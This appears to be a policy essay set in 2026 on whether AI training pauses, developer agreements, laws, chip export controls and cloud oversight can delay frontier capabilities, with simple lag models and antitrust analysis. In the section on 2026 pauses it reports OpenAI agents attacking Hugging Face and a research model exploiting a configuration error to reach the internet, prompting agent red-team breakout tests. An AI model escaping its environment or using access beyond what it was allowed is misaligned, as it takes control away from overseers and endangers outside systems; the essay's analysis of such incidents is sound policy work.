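Anthropic kept developing stronger models while it withheld Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 followed within about two months and, by Z.ai's figures, scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench, about 20 points more than Mythos Preview. So when GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on that test, Anthropic still had a stronger model to offer its selected defenders. OpenAI had made a further advance with Astra by September.

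This continued progress helps explain why the leaders stayed ahead even as open models reached April's level. In the harder of Vals AI's two networks, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's restricted model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's. Attackers who need the stronger model may still be unable to get it, but those for whom DeepSeek's is good enough no longer need an American company's permission.

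## Pausing training: do rivals and followers slow too?

Anthropic went on to train Mythos 5 while it withheld Mythos Preview. A training pause delays the next model itself, so there is nothing new to steal or distil, as there is when a finished model is withheld. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

A developer can also use a withheld model to help build its successor. Anthropic has begun to limit this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable, though work on alignment, security and safety may go ahead. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, and that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking that the company keeps to the 14-day limit.

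But one company's pause prevents a new model only at that company. How much everyone else loses depends on how far behind the other developers are and how much they rely on the company that paused.

### How late the next capability arrives

The following model is only an illustration. A leader advances at a steady speed. A follower trails it by λ months and normally moves at the same speed, but a share *d* of the follower's progress depends on the leader. If the leader stops, the follower continues at 1 − d of its normal speed, so it needs λ/(1 − d) months to reach the point where the leader stopped. The leader resumes after T months. Whichever of them gets there first supplies the next capability level, which therefore arrives late by

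min(T, λ/(1 − d))

| Who carries on | Lag (λ) | Dependence (d) | Delay from a 12-month pause | Delay from a six-week pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight follower | 4 months | 0 | 4 months | six weeks |
| Open-weight follower | 4 months | 0.5 | 8 months | six weeks |
| Closed rival | 1 month | 0 | 1 month | 1 month |
| Closed rival | 1 month | 0.5 | 2 months | six weeks |

A pause delays the next level by its full length only if it ends before anyone catches up. If the nearest rival is four months behind, a six-week pause meets that condition whatever the value of d. If the nearest rival is one month behind, it does so only when d is above about 0.28.

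A leader with both kinds of competitor has to worry about the nearer one. If it stopped for a year with a rival a month behind, the frontier would be delayed by one or two months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. No company can gain that much time by itself in a race this close.

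The calculation is different for someone who can only get open-weight models, such as an attacker whom the closed developers refuse. He always has to wait for the follower, so a pause affects him only if it slows the follower. If d is zero, he gets the capability on the same day as before, even if the leader stops for a year. If d is 0.5, a six-week pause delays him by three weeks and a 12-month pause by four months. Those figures assume that every developer the follower learns from stops at the same time. If only one of three equally useful leaders pauses for six weeks, the delay falls to about a week, or less if the follower learns more from the other two.

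The model also slows the follower too soon. A leader that stops training usually leaves its existing models on sale, so a follower four months behind can keep learning from them until it catches up, and only then has to make progress on its own. On that assumption, with d at 0.5, a capability that the leader would have reached immediately is four months late rather than eight. One that the leader would have reached three months later is seven months late, because the follower covers those last three months of progress at half speed. thezvi seems to expect something like this of China. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and he particularly doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

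### How much followers depend on the leaders

The most useful estimate of dependence concerns Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites it from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months. The remaining gap is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, according to ChinaTalk.

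These lags imply a value for d. A developer that would trail by 13 months without help needs about 13 months to reach today's frontier by itself. If λ/(1 − d) is 13 and λ is 6.5, then d is 0.5. ChinaTalk suggests adding two months to Epoch's seven, because American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. With a nine-month lag, d falls to about 0.3.

Both values depend on the 13-month figure, which is rough. IFP had little evidence beyond examples like DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, whereas IFP's figures imply about 11 months. The 13-month figure also assumes that Chinese compute will grow as fast as American compute has. Epoch found China's share falling, so catching up unaided could take longer.

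Followers depend on leaders for more than distillation. ChinaTalk's author prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where riding close behind someone reduces wind resistance. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and for the environments in which models learn by trial and error. Months later, vendors often sell the same material to others far more cheaply. Followers also learn which methods work, and may pick up secrets from spies or at parties. The author therefore suspects followers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months.

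American developers have published some figures on how much others copy from their models. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its models by Chinese developers, and attributed roughly 13 million of them to MiniMax, which concentrated on coding. ChinaTalk reports 151 million exchanges in a campaign by Alibaba that came to light in September and also targeted software engineering and long tasks. These figures suggest that Chinese developers find the outputs worth collecting, but they don't measure how much the outputs improved their models, since 151 million exchanges could teach a model a great deal or mostly repeat what it had already learned.

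Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass collection. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers obtain by 90–99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

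Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A developer who uses Claude to write software has to see the files it edits and the tests it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. Competitors can train on those actions and check the results by running the code. Building exploits is a kind of coding, so followers may depend on the leaders more for this skill than for most others. But Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking through practice in its own environments, which suggests a determined follower can do without the leader's outputs.

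If the safeguards ended copying, Chinese models would gradually fall further behind and depend less on American ones. By IFP's figures, λ would rise towards 13 months while d fell towards zero, and λ/(1 − d) would stay at 13 months. So stopping distillation delays cheaper models, but it doesn't much change how long American developers could all pause before China overtook them.

Most people who make claims about dependence stand to gain from them. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic claimed that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. It called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would also weaken its cheaper competitors. Anthropic denied that it was trying to protect its business, and it opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, although such a ban would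 have protected its business more. The ChinaTalk article argues that America has room to slow down, and high dependence would support that argument. Chinese developers have the opposite incentive, because a reputation for original work attracts customers and researchers.

In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei granted that DeepSeek had made some important innovations, a concession that deserves more weight because it went against his interest. He said the innovations fit an existing trend in which the cost of a given quality of model falls roughly fourfold a year. ChinaTalk also credits Chinese developers with notable advances in efficiency, though it says American advances are far more numerous and each country benefits from the other's. Astral Codex Ten likewise says most advances in either country spread quickly to the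 other. A paused leader could therefore learn from its followers too, and lose less ground than the simple model implies.

A d between 0.3 and 0.5 seems a fair guess for Chinese developers' dependence on all the American leaders together. At 0.5, a six-month pause by all of them would shrink their 6.5-month lead by three months. This gives little support to Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, unless the pause lasts about a year or the lead is already much smaller than it looks.

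American developers could also keep training with less compute. IFP equates a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, with a 13-month lead. By that relation, giving up half their compute would remove one doubling and shorten their lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk's author expects such limits to reduce the American lead without ending it.

How much closed American rivals depend on each other is harder to estimate. They follow each other's ideas, as several did after OpenAI's o1. Amodei concedes that when Anthropic is ahead, it "also accelerates the field". This suggests d is above zero, but it could easily be too low for a rival a month behind to notice a six-week pause.

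### What happened in 2026

Three training pauses in 2026 offer some evidence of how rivals behave.

| Developer and dates | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests with teams of agents |
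| Anthropic, November to January, at least six weeks | Pre-training of the next model | Smaller-scale research, sales and new releases |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also stopped many research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays. Some of the slowdown will outlast the pause, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. OpenAI still released Astra to customers in September.

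PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Even if Meta was speeding up, it may have planned to do so before OpenAI said anything.

The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to move between systems, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI said training resumed 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. It must have trained the model earlier, so the release wasn't a response to the pause, but customers were getting a new model while OpenAI's training was paused.

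A rival would have had trouble matching OpenAI's pause, because OpenAI did not promptly announce that it had resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. By then training had been running for 22 days, twice as long as the pause.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's development from 12 August to 29 October, a period that included the whole September pause. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A year-on-year comparison can't show what Anthropic did in a particular 11 days, but nothing in the estimate suggests that the company slowed down when OpenAI did.

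Anthropic's delay was also partly public before the announcement on 30 November. The blog Tech Trenches found a mention in the company's 26 October share prospectus of a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

How much it moved is less clear. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. Even a genuine pause can set progress back by less than six weeks. If Anthropic's compute grows as fast as the world's, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 15 per cent more compute. Together with the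 research that continued, this may help explain why Eli Lifland's group expects dangerous capabilities to arrive only two to three days later.

OpenAI did not commit to a matching delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Tech Trenches points out that their proposal has no numerical threshold or timeline. According to UA.News, they want standards for the whole industry because otherwise a cautious company would lose out to less cautious ones.

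The three pauses add up to almost ten weeks, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not stop at the same time. If two equally advanced companies take turns pausing, one of them is always working at the frontier, and the next capability may not be delayed. The three cases suggest that a rival won't stop merely because another company has, but such short pauses can't establish how rivals would react to one lasting a year.

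### Where customers, staff and chips go

If a company pauses training and its customers, staff or chips move to a rival, the rival may speed up.

Customers have little reason to leave when a pause begins, because the current models stay on sale. Anthropic even released new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, the same month the delayed run was due to start. The loss would come later, when a rival's next model is ready and Anthropic's is not, so it can't appear in 2026 sales. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. ChinaTalk expects that American developers would lose some business if they all slowed down, but not necessarily to Chinese companies.

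The rise in Anthropic's share price is only weak evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. But the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

The known staff moves were inside Anthropic, so no rival gains from them. Dozens of engineers had already switched from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and over 100 more employees were following. If the engineers stay in their new jobs after January, the moves may also slow Anthropic for longer than the delay does.

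A longer pause might drive away researchers who want to train frontier models, but it might also attract others. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice after hearing this from candidates who had turned them down. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing too fast, so he might have been more willing to stay at a slower company.

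Chips are the easiest of the three to move. Anthropic rents most of its compute, and by Josh You's estimate its spending on compute and infrastructure approached $10 billion in the third quarter. Six weeks at that rate costs about $4.5 billion, so leaving a tenth of the chips idle for that long would waste about $450 million. That gives the company a strong incentive to use them to serve more customers, run safety experiments or do further post-training on existing models. None of these uses gives rivals more chips, but they are one reason a pause in pre-training saves so little compute.

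In a longer pause, Anthropic might end its leases, and the owners would look for other tenants. SpaceXAI's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows that chips can pass between direct competitors. In the discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one participant takes that lease as a sign that SpaceXAI is not close to the frontier, since otherwise it would have kept the chips. If Anthropic gave up the Colossus 1 chips, SpaceXAI could use them to train its own models.

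How much a rival gains from such chips depends on its size. If Anthropic released a tenth of the compute it was using at the end of 2025, that would free about 119,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI got them, its compute would rise by 7 per cent, which would speed up its progress by about nine days, according to IFP's relation. A developer that had only 119,000 H100-equivalents would double its compute and gain over three months. Both figures assume that the rival keeps the chips. It would gain much less from using them for six weeks, and Anthropic would be unlikely to give up scarce chips that it needs again in January.

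### The case against stopping alone

In June, Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the other leading developers joined. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of them would always refuse. The November delay did not depend on other developers, but Anthropic decides when it ends, and may extend it beyond six weeks if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

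Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends the refusal to stop altogether. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and 60 per cent when anyone else does, then stopping is a bad bet, even for a company that thinks the risk is terrible. If Anthropic had a 30 per cent chance of being first, staying in the race would raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to 66 per cent.

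The argument is sound if the other companies behave the same way whether or not Anthropic takes part. But Amodei himself says being ahead accelerates the field. If Anthropic's exit let the others work more slowly and carefully, raising their chance of success from 60 to 66 per cent, stopping would be as good as continuing. Nobody knows whether an exit would have an effect of that size. The 80 and 60 per cent figures are only examples, and a company is likely to overestimate how much safer it is than its competitors.

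Dearnaley's argument is much weaker against a short delay than against stopping for good, which ends a company's chance of being first. A company that pauses for six weeks loses at most six weeks of its lead. If it uses the time to secure its weights against theft, it may protect more of that lead than it loses.

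## Joint restraint, law and control of chips

When one developer pauses, rivals only a few months behind can take its place. If everyone near the frontier stopped together, buyers would have to wait for a developer further back. The developers could agree to stop, or a government could order them to. A government could also slow developers outside its jurisdiction by keeping chips from them.

### An agreement among developers

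When Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September, he linked to a letter that employees of AI companies had published in July. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Their agreement committed them to little. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

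On 29 September the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures slows training by itself. Amodei welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also warned that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

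A developer can want everyone to keep an agreement and still gain by breaking it. Suppose each of five developers would lose $1 billion a month by pausing, and each pause makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $400 million a month to each of the five. If all five pause, each gains 5 × 0.4 − 1 = $1 billion a month. A developer that keeps training while the other four pause gains 4 × 0.4 = $1.6 billion a month. Training is worth $600 million a month more to it than pausing, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, nobody pauses, and each misses out on the $1 billion a month it would have gained from a joint pause.

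Verification changes the calculation because the other developers can respond to cheating. Suppose the agreement lasts a year and the other four resume training as soon as they discover a violation. Keeping the agreement is then worth $12 billion. Cheating is worth $1.6 billion a month until discovery, so it pays only if it stays hidden for more than seven and a half months. Inspectors therefore don't have to be very quick. But a fixed end date weakens the agreement, since a developer that cheats in the last few weeks has little left to lose. And a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated won't value the other pauses at $400 million, so it may not want an agreement at all.

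Amodei proposes using embedded evaluators as inspectors, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could probably tell whether a large training run had begun, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. They would find it harder to judge whether a company's alignment work was good enough to justify starting one. thezvi thinks companies are giving evaluators less than full access partly because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide.

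OpenAI's call for common standards draws on its own September pause, which it says hurt its competitive position (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). Altman and Brockman propose requiring a developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model does. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

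To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed as a shared metric on 22 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

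perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Pachocki admits that the figures are hard to compare between developers. One likely reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has about 2.5. Developers could solve this by agreeing on a test passage and averaging over characters.

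Other problems are harder to fix. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploit score by giving the same base model more practice. A threshold based on perplexity alone would probably have missed that, so detecting dangerous skills like hacking would depend mostly on the other tests.

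### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally lets a company slow its own work, but restricts agreements between competitors to do so. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down largely through the executives' public exchange on 12 September. On their theory, a slowdown works like a price rise, because subscribers pay the same fee for a worse model than competition would have given them.

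The evidence Fortune describes for an agreement seems thin. Four executives endorsed an idea in public, and the companies' later behaviour doesn't look coordinated. Anthropic released a new model two days into OpenAI's September pause. But a company's lawyers may advise against joint talks even if they expect to win, and a real agreement to pause would give the next plaintiffs a much stronger case.

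Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption. Current and former antitrust officials have mostly been sceptical of an exemption, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor Lina Khan said existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

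These officials mostly have in mind the exchange of technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share details of cyber threats, such as the signatures of malicious software, without raising antitrust concerns. By analogy, Anthropic could probably tell OpenAI about a new way to get round a model's safeguards. A promise that neither would start its next training run before March is much closer to an agreement to limit output, and the 2014 statement doesn't cover it.

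The Justice Department could review a specific plan in advance or publish new guidance. Either step would show how the agencies intend to use their discretion, but it wouldn't bind courts or stop customers from suing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. A Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the most acute case of this problem. The safest route may be for the companies to ask Congress for rules, which the September plaintiffs say they don't object to.

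### What a law would reach

A law can stop a willing seller, as the European Union's rule on drug exports did. A law also removes much of the temptation to defect from joint restraint, because a company that trains in secret risks punishment as well as its rivals' response.

Amodei's November proposal would regulate training as well as sales. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, and government agencies or licensed private testers would test it. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. The authorities could also block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that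 complied would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

These rules would reach open-weight models too. In July Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on them, but that every model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release (ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026)). Whether this would amount to a ban depends on what the testers measure. Because users can weaken an open model's safeguards, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3, testers ought to judge it by what it can do without those safeguards. A closed model that is excellent at building exploits might pass because its developer can block and monitor dangerous requests, but an open model with the same skill would probably fail. A rule that applies equally to open and closed models could therefore still prohibit the strongest open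 ones.

American law has much less power over a foreign developer. It could forbid American companies to host or use an untested Chinese model, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing the weights in China, and a ban would hardly deter an attacker from using them. The Trump administration has threatened sanctions on Chinese developers over distillation, as ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports. Sanctions can hurt a developer that wants foreign customers or investors, but they can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

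In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its newest models, an order it has reportedly since lifted. The department could expect Anthropic to obey because the models are closed and run on servers Anthropic controls, and because the company is subject to American law. Z.ai meets neither condition for GLM-5.3.

A law that binds only American developers also uses up their lead. Suppose the waiting period delays each new generation of models by its full length, and Chinese developers are six months behind and don't slow down. With a 90-day wait, the lead would be gone after two generations, and with a 60-day wait after three. If half of the Chinese developers' progress depends on the American leaders, the lead would last twice as long. These figures are pessimistic because the American companies could use the new model for other work during the wait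 and continue their research with older ones. Still, the possible loss of the lead explains why Amodei combines his domestic rules with tighter controls on China.

Critics also doubt that the rules would have much force at home. thezvi supports audited risk reports but expects that a determined company could game them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California AI law, but actually follows a separate policy. Other critics want a much stronger law. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Such a ban would permanently stop the leading American companies from supplying this kind of AI, but China could still develop it unless it agreed to a similar ban. So far the two governments have agreed only on a hotline for reporting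 incidents and on further talks.

Congress had passed little on AI by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this might change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, although the White House may resist. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. With cheaper models only four to eight months behind the frontier, a law that takes a year to pass will come too late for the capabilities that prompted it, so it would have to be written for later ones.

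### Keeping chips from followers

Export controls on chips are the best real-world test of whether concentrated compute can be a chokepoint, because they don't require the follower's cooperation. The United States forbids the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands doesn't allow ASML to sell its EUV machines there. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in China's ability to catch up. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security, so his employer competes with the companies he wanted to restrict. Still, his testimony gives a good reason to focus on chips, which is that compute is the main resource China lacks. The country has plenty of engineers, and in 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity,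 over ten times as much as the United States.

Advanced chips still reach China despite the controls, some of them through smuggling. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Anthropic. If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, that would be 50,000 chips, or about 5 per cent of the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The share would be higher if the chips were better than H100s. American officials and press reports also say that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

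Chinese companies can also legally rent the chips abroad, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Rented chips count fully as replacements in a leakage calculation, since a developer doesn't care which country its model was trained in.

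It is harder to say how fast China can replace foreign chips with its own, and Anthropic's figures are inconsistent. In December 2025 Chhabra said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that American designers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Together these figures imply a 400-fold difference in computing power. Five months later Anthropic cited a projection that Huawei's output in 2026 would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which implies only a 25-fold difference. Including Google's and Amazon's chips in the American total explains only a little of the discrepancy. The smaller difference seems more realistic, given that Huawei is now China's largest source of new computing power. Huawei and China's foundries also have a protected home market while the controls last, so leakage may grow with time, as it does in models of the oil market.

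To prevent this, the United States and its allies would have to control older deep-ultraviolet machines and their servicing as well as EUV. Chinese foundries use the older machines to make their advanced chips and depend on foreign companies to service them. Anthropic also wants to close these loopholes. Amodei has urged Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, which he says would strengthen controls on chips and chipmaking equipment (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)).

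The benefit would probably be a longer lag. Chinese developers that rent half of their compute abroad would release their models about three months later if they lost access to it, by the Institute for Progress's relation between compute and lead. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A 12-month lead requires about 13 times China's compute by the same relation, and a 24-month lead about 170 times. The study that Anthropic cites estimates that stronger controls would give America about 11 times China's compute. A 12-month lead is therefore nearly plausible, but a 24-month lead depends on Anthropic's prediction that an advantage in compute will compound as models do more of the research.

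Experience so far suggests that the controls have limited Chinese developers without stopping them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 while the controls were in force. Without them, Chinese developers would presumably have had more compute and released such models sooner, or trained better ones. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint, which is better evidence than an American competitor's opinion. But a model that can build exploits still became freely available in August 2026.

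### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

A rule against remote access would depend on data-centre owners, since only they can see who is renting. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should act as intermediaries for regulators. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what kind of work those customers do and cut off those that break the rules.

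They could do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. A provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long. Suppose a customer uses 10,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Patterns in power use and network traffic can help distinguish a training run from a service that answers users' questions.

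Such records could also help verify a pause. Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic most of its chips, could probably tell whether it had delayed its training run. This works less well for Google and SpaceXAI, which train on their own chips and would be reporting on themselves.

A customer renting computing power can try to hide by using shell companies or dividing its work among several providers. A single training run is difficult to divide because the chips have to exchange data constantly over fast connections, but many smaller jobs are easy to spread out. Foreign data centres are a bigger gap in the controls. An American rule can bind Microsoft's data centre in Malaysia more easily than one owned by a local company. The United States' best leverage over the local owner is that company's need for more American chips, so rental controls work only as long as sales controls do.

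Cloud providers also have little reason to check on their customers voluntarily. A provider that turns away a large customer loses the revenue, and the customer may find another provider the same day. A law requiring every provider to check would remove this competitive disadvantage, but customers with legitimate secrets would still have reason to object.

### Capture, power and access for defenders

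In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, in which an industry's established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a system in which makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generics and make it so expensive that none reach the market.

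The charge has more force against mandatory testing than against the waiting period. Testing would add costs that a rich company can easily afford, and it would favour closed models for the reasons above. Anthropic sells closed models, and open ones are its cheapest competition. The waiting period would mainly restrict whoever has the most capable model, which has often been Anthropic. A company trying only to hold back its competitors would be unlikely to propose it. Congress could also reduce the risk of capture by applying the rules only to the largest training runs or the most dangerous capabilities, which would exempt a start-up adapting a small model. The rules would still restrict a developer that wants to publish a very capable model, but that is their purpose.

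Amodei's motives matter less than these effects, because a company can propose a good rule out of self-interest or sincerely propose one that entrenches its own position.

The objection that a chokepoint concentrates power applies to every version of one, including one that nobody designed for profit. Whoever can deny attackers a capability can also deny it to a competitor, a foreign ally or a political opponent. The June order covered all foreign nationals, friendly or not. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Cloud providers would also be awkward gatekeepers, because Google and Microsoft would be inspecting companies that compete with their own models. Altman and Brockman say they want "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed",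 according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

A few companies already have this power and use it with little outside control. Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing by itself. A law could require published criteria, independent testers and a right of appeal, none of which a private decision has to include. Nick Rowley, the lead attorney in the antitrust suit, warns against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies. These points favour public rules over private ones, but how reassuring public rules are depends on the government in charge, and a government with fuller control of a chokepoint can do more damage by misusing it.

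Defenders need access to AI models for the same reason attackers want it, which is to find security bugs. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. When Washington considered restricting open models in July, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter against it. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups and other small companies, said a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies that use open models. Some signatories clearly stood to gain, since more open models mean more demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's data centres. But defenders can need open models, as Hugging Face found when it had difficulty getting help from closed ones after its own breach.

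The usual reply is to give vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. This works well for Apple or Cloudflare, but badly for a volunteer who maintains a widely used library in her spare time, or for a hospital whose only IT employee has never heard of the programme. A law could require developers to serve such people, for example by running the model on their code and sending them the fixes, so that they never need access to the model. Chip controls allow no such exception. If ByteDance can't buy a chip, it also can't use that chip to find and fix flaws in its software, which hundreds of millions of people outside China use.
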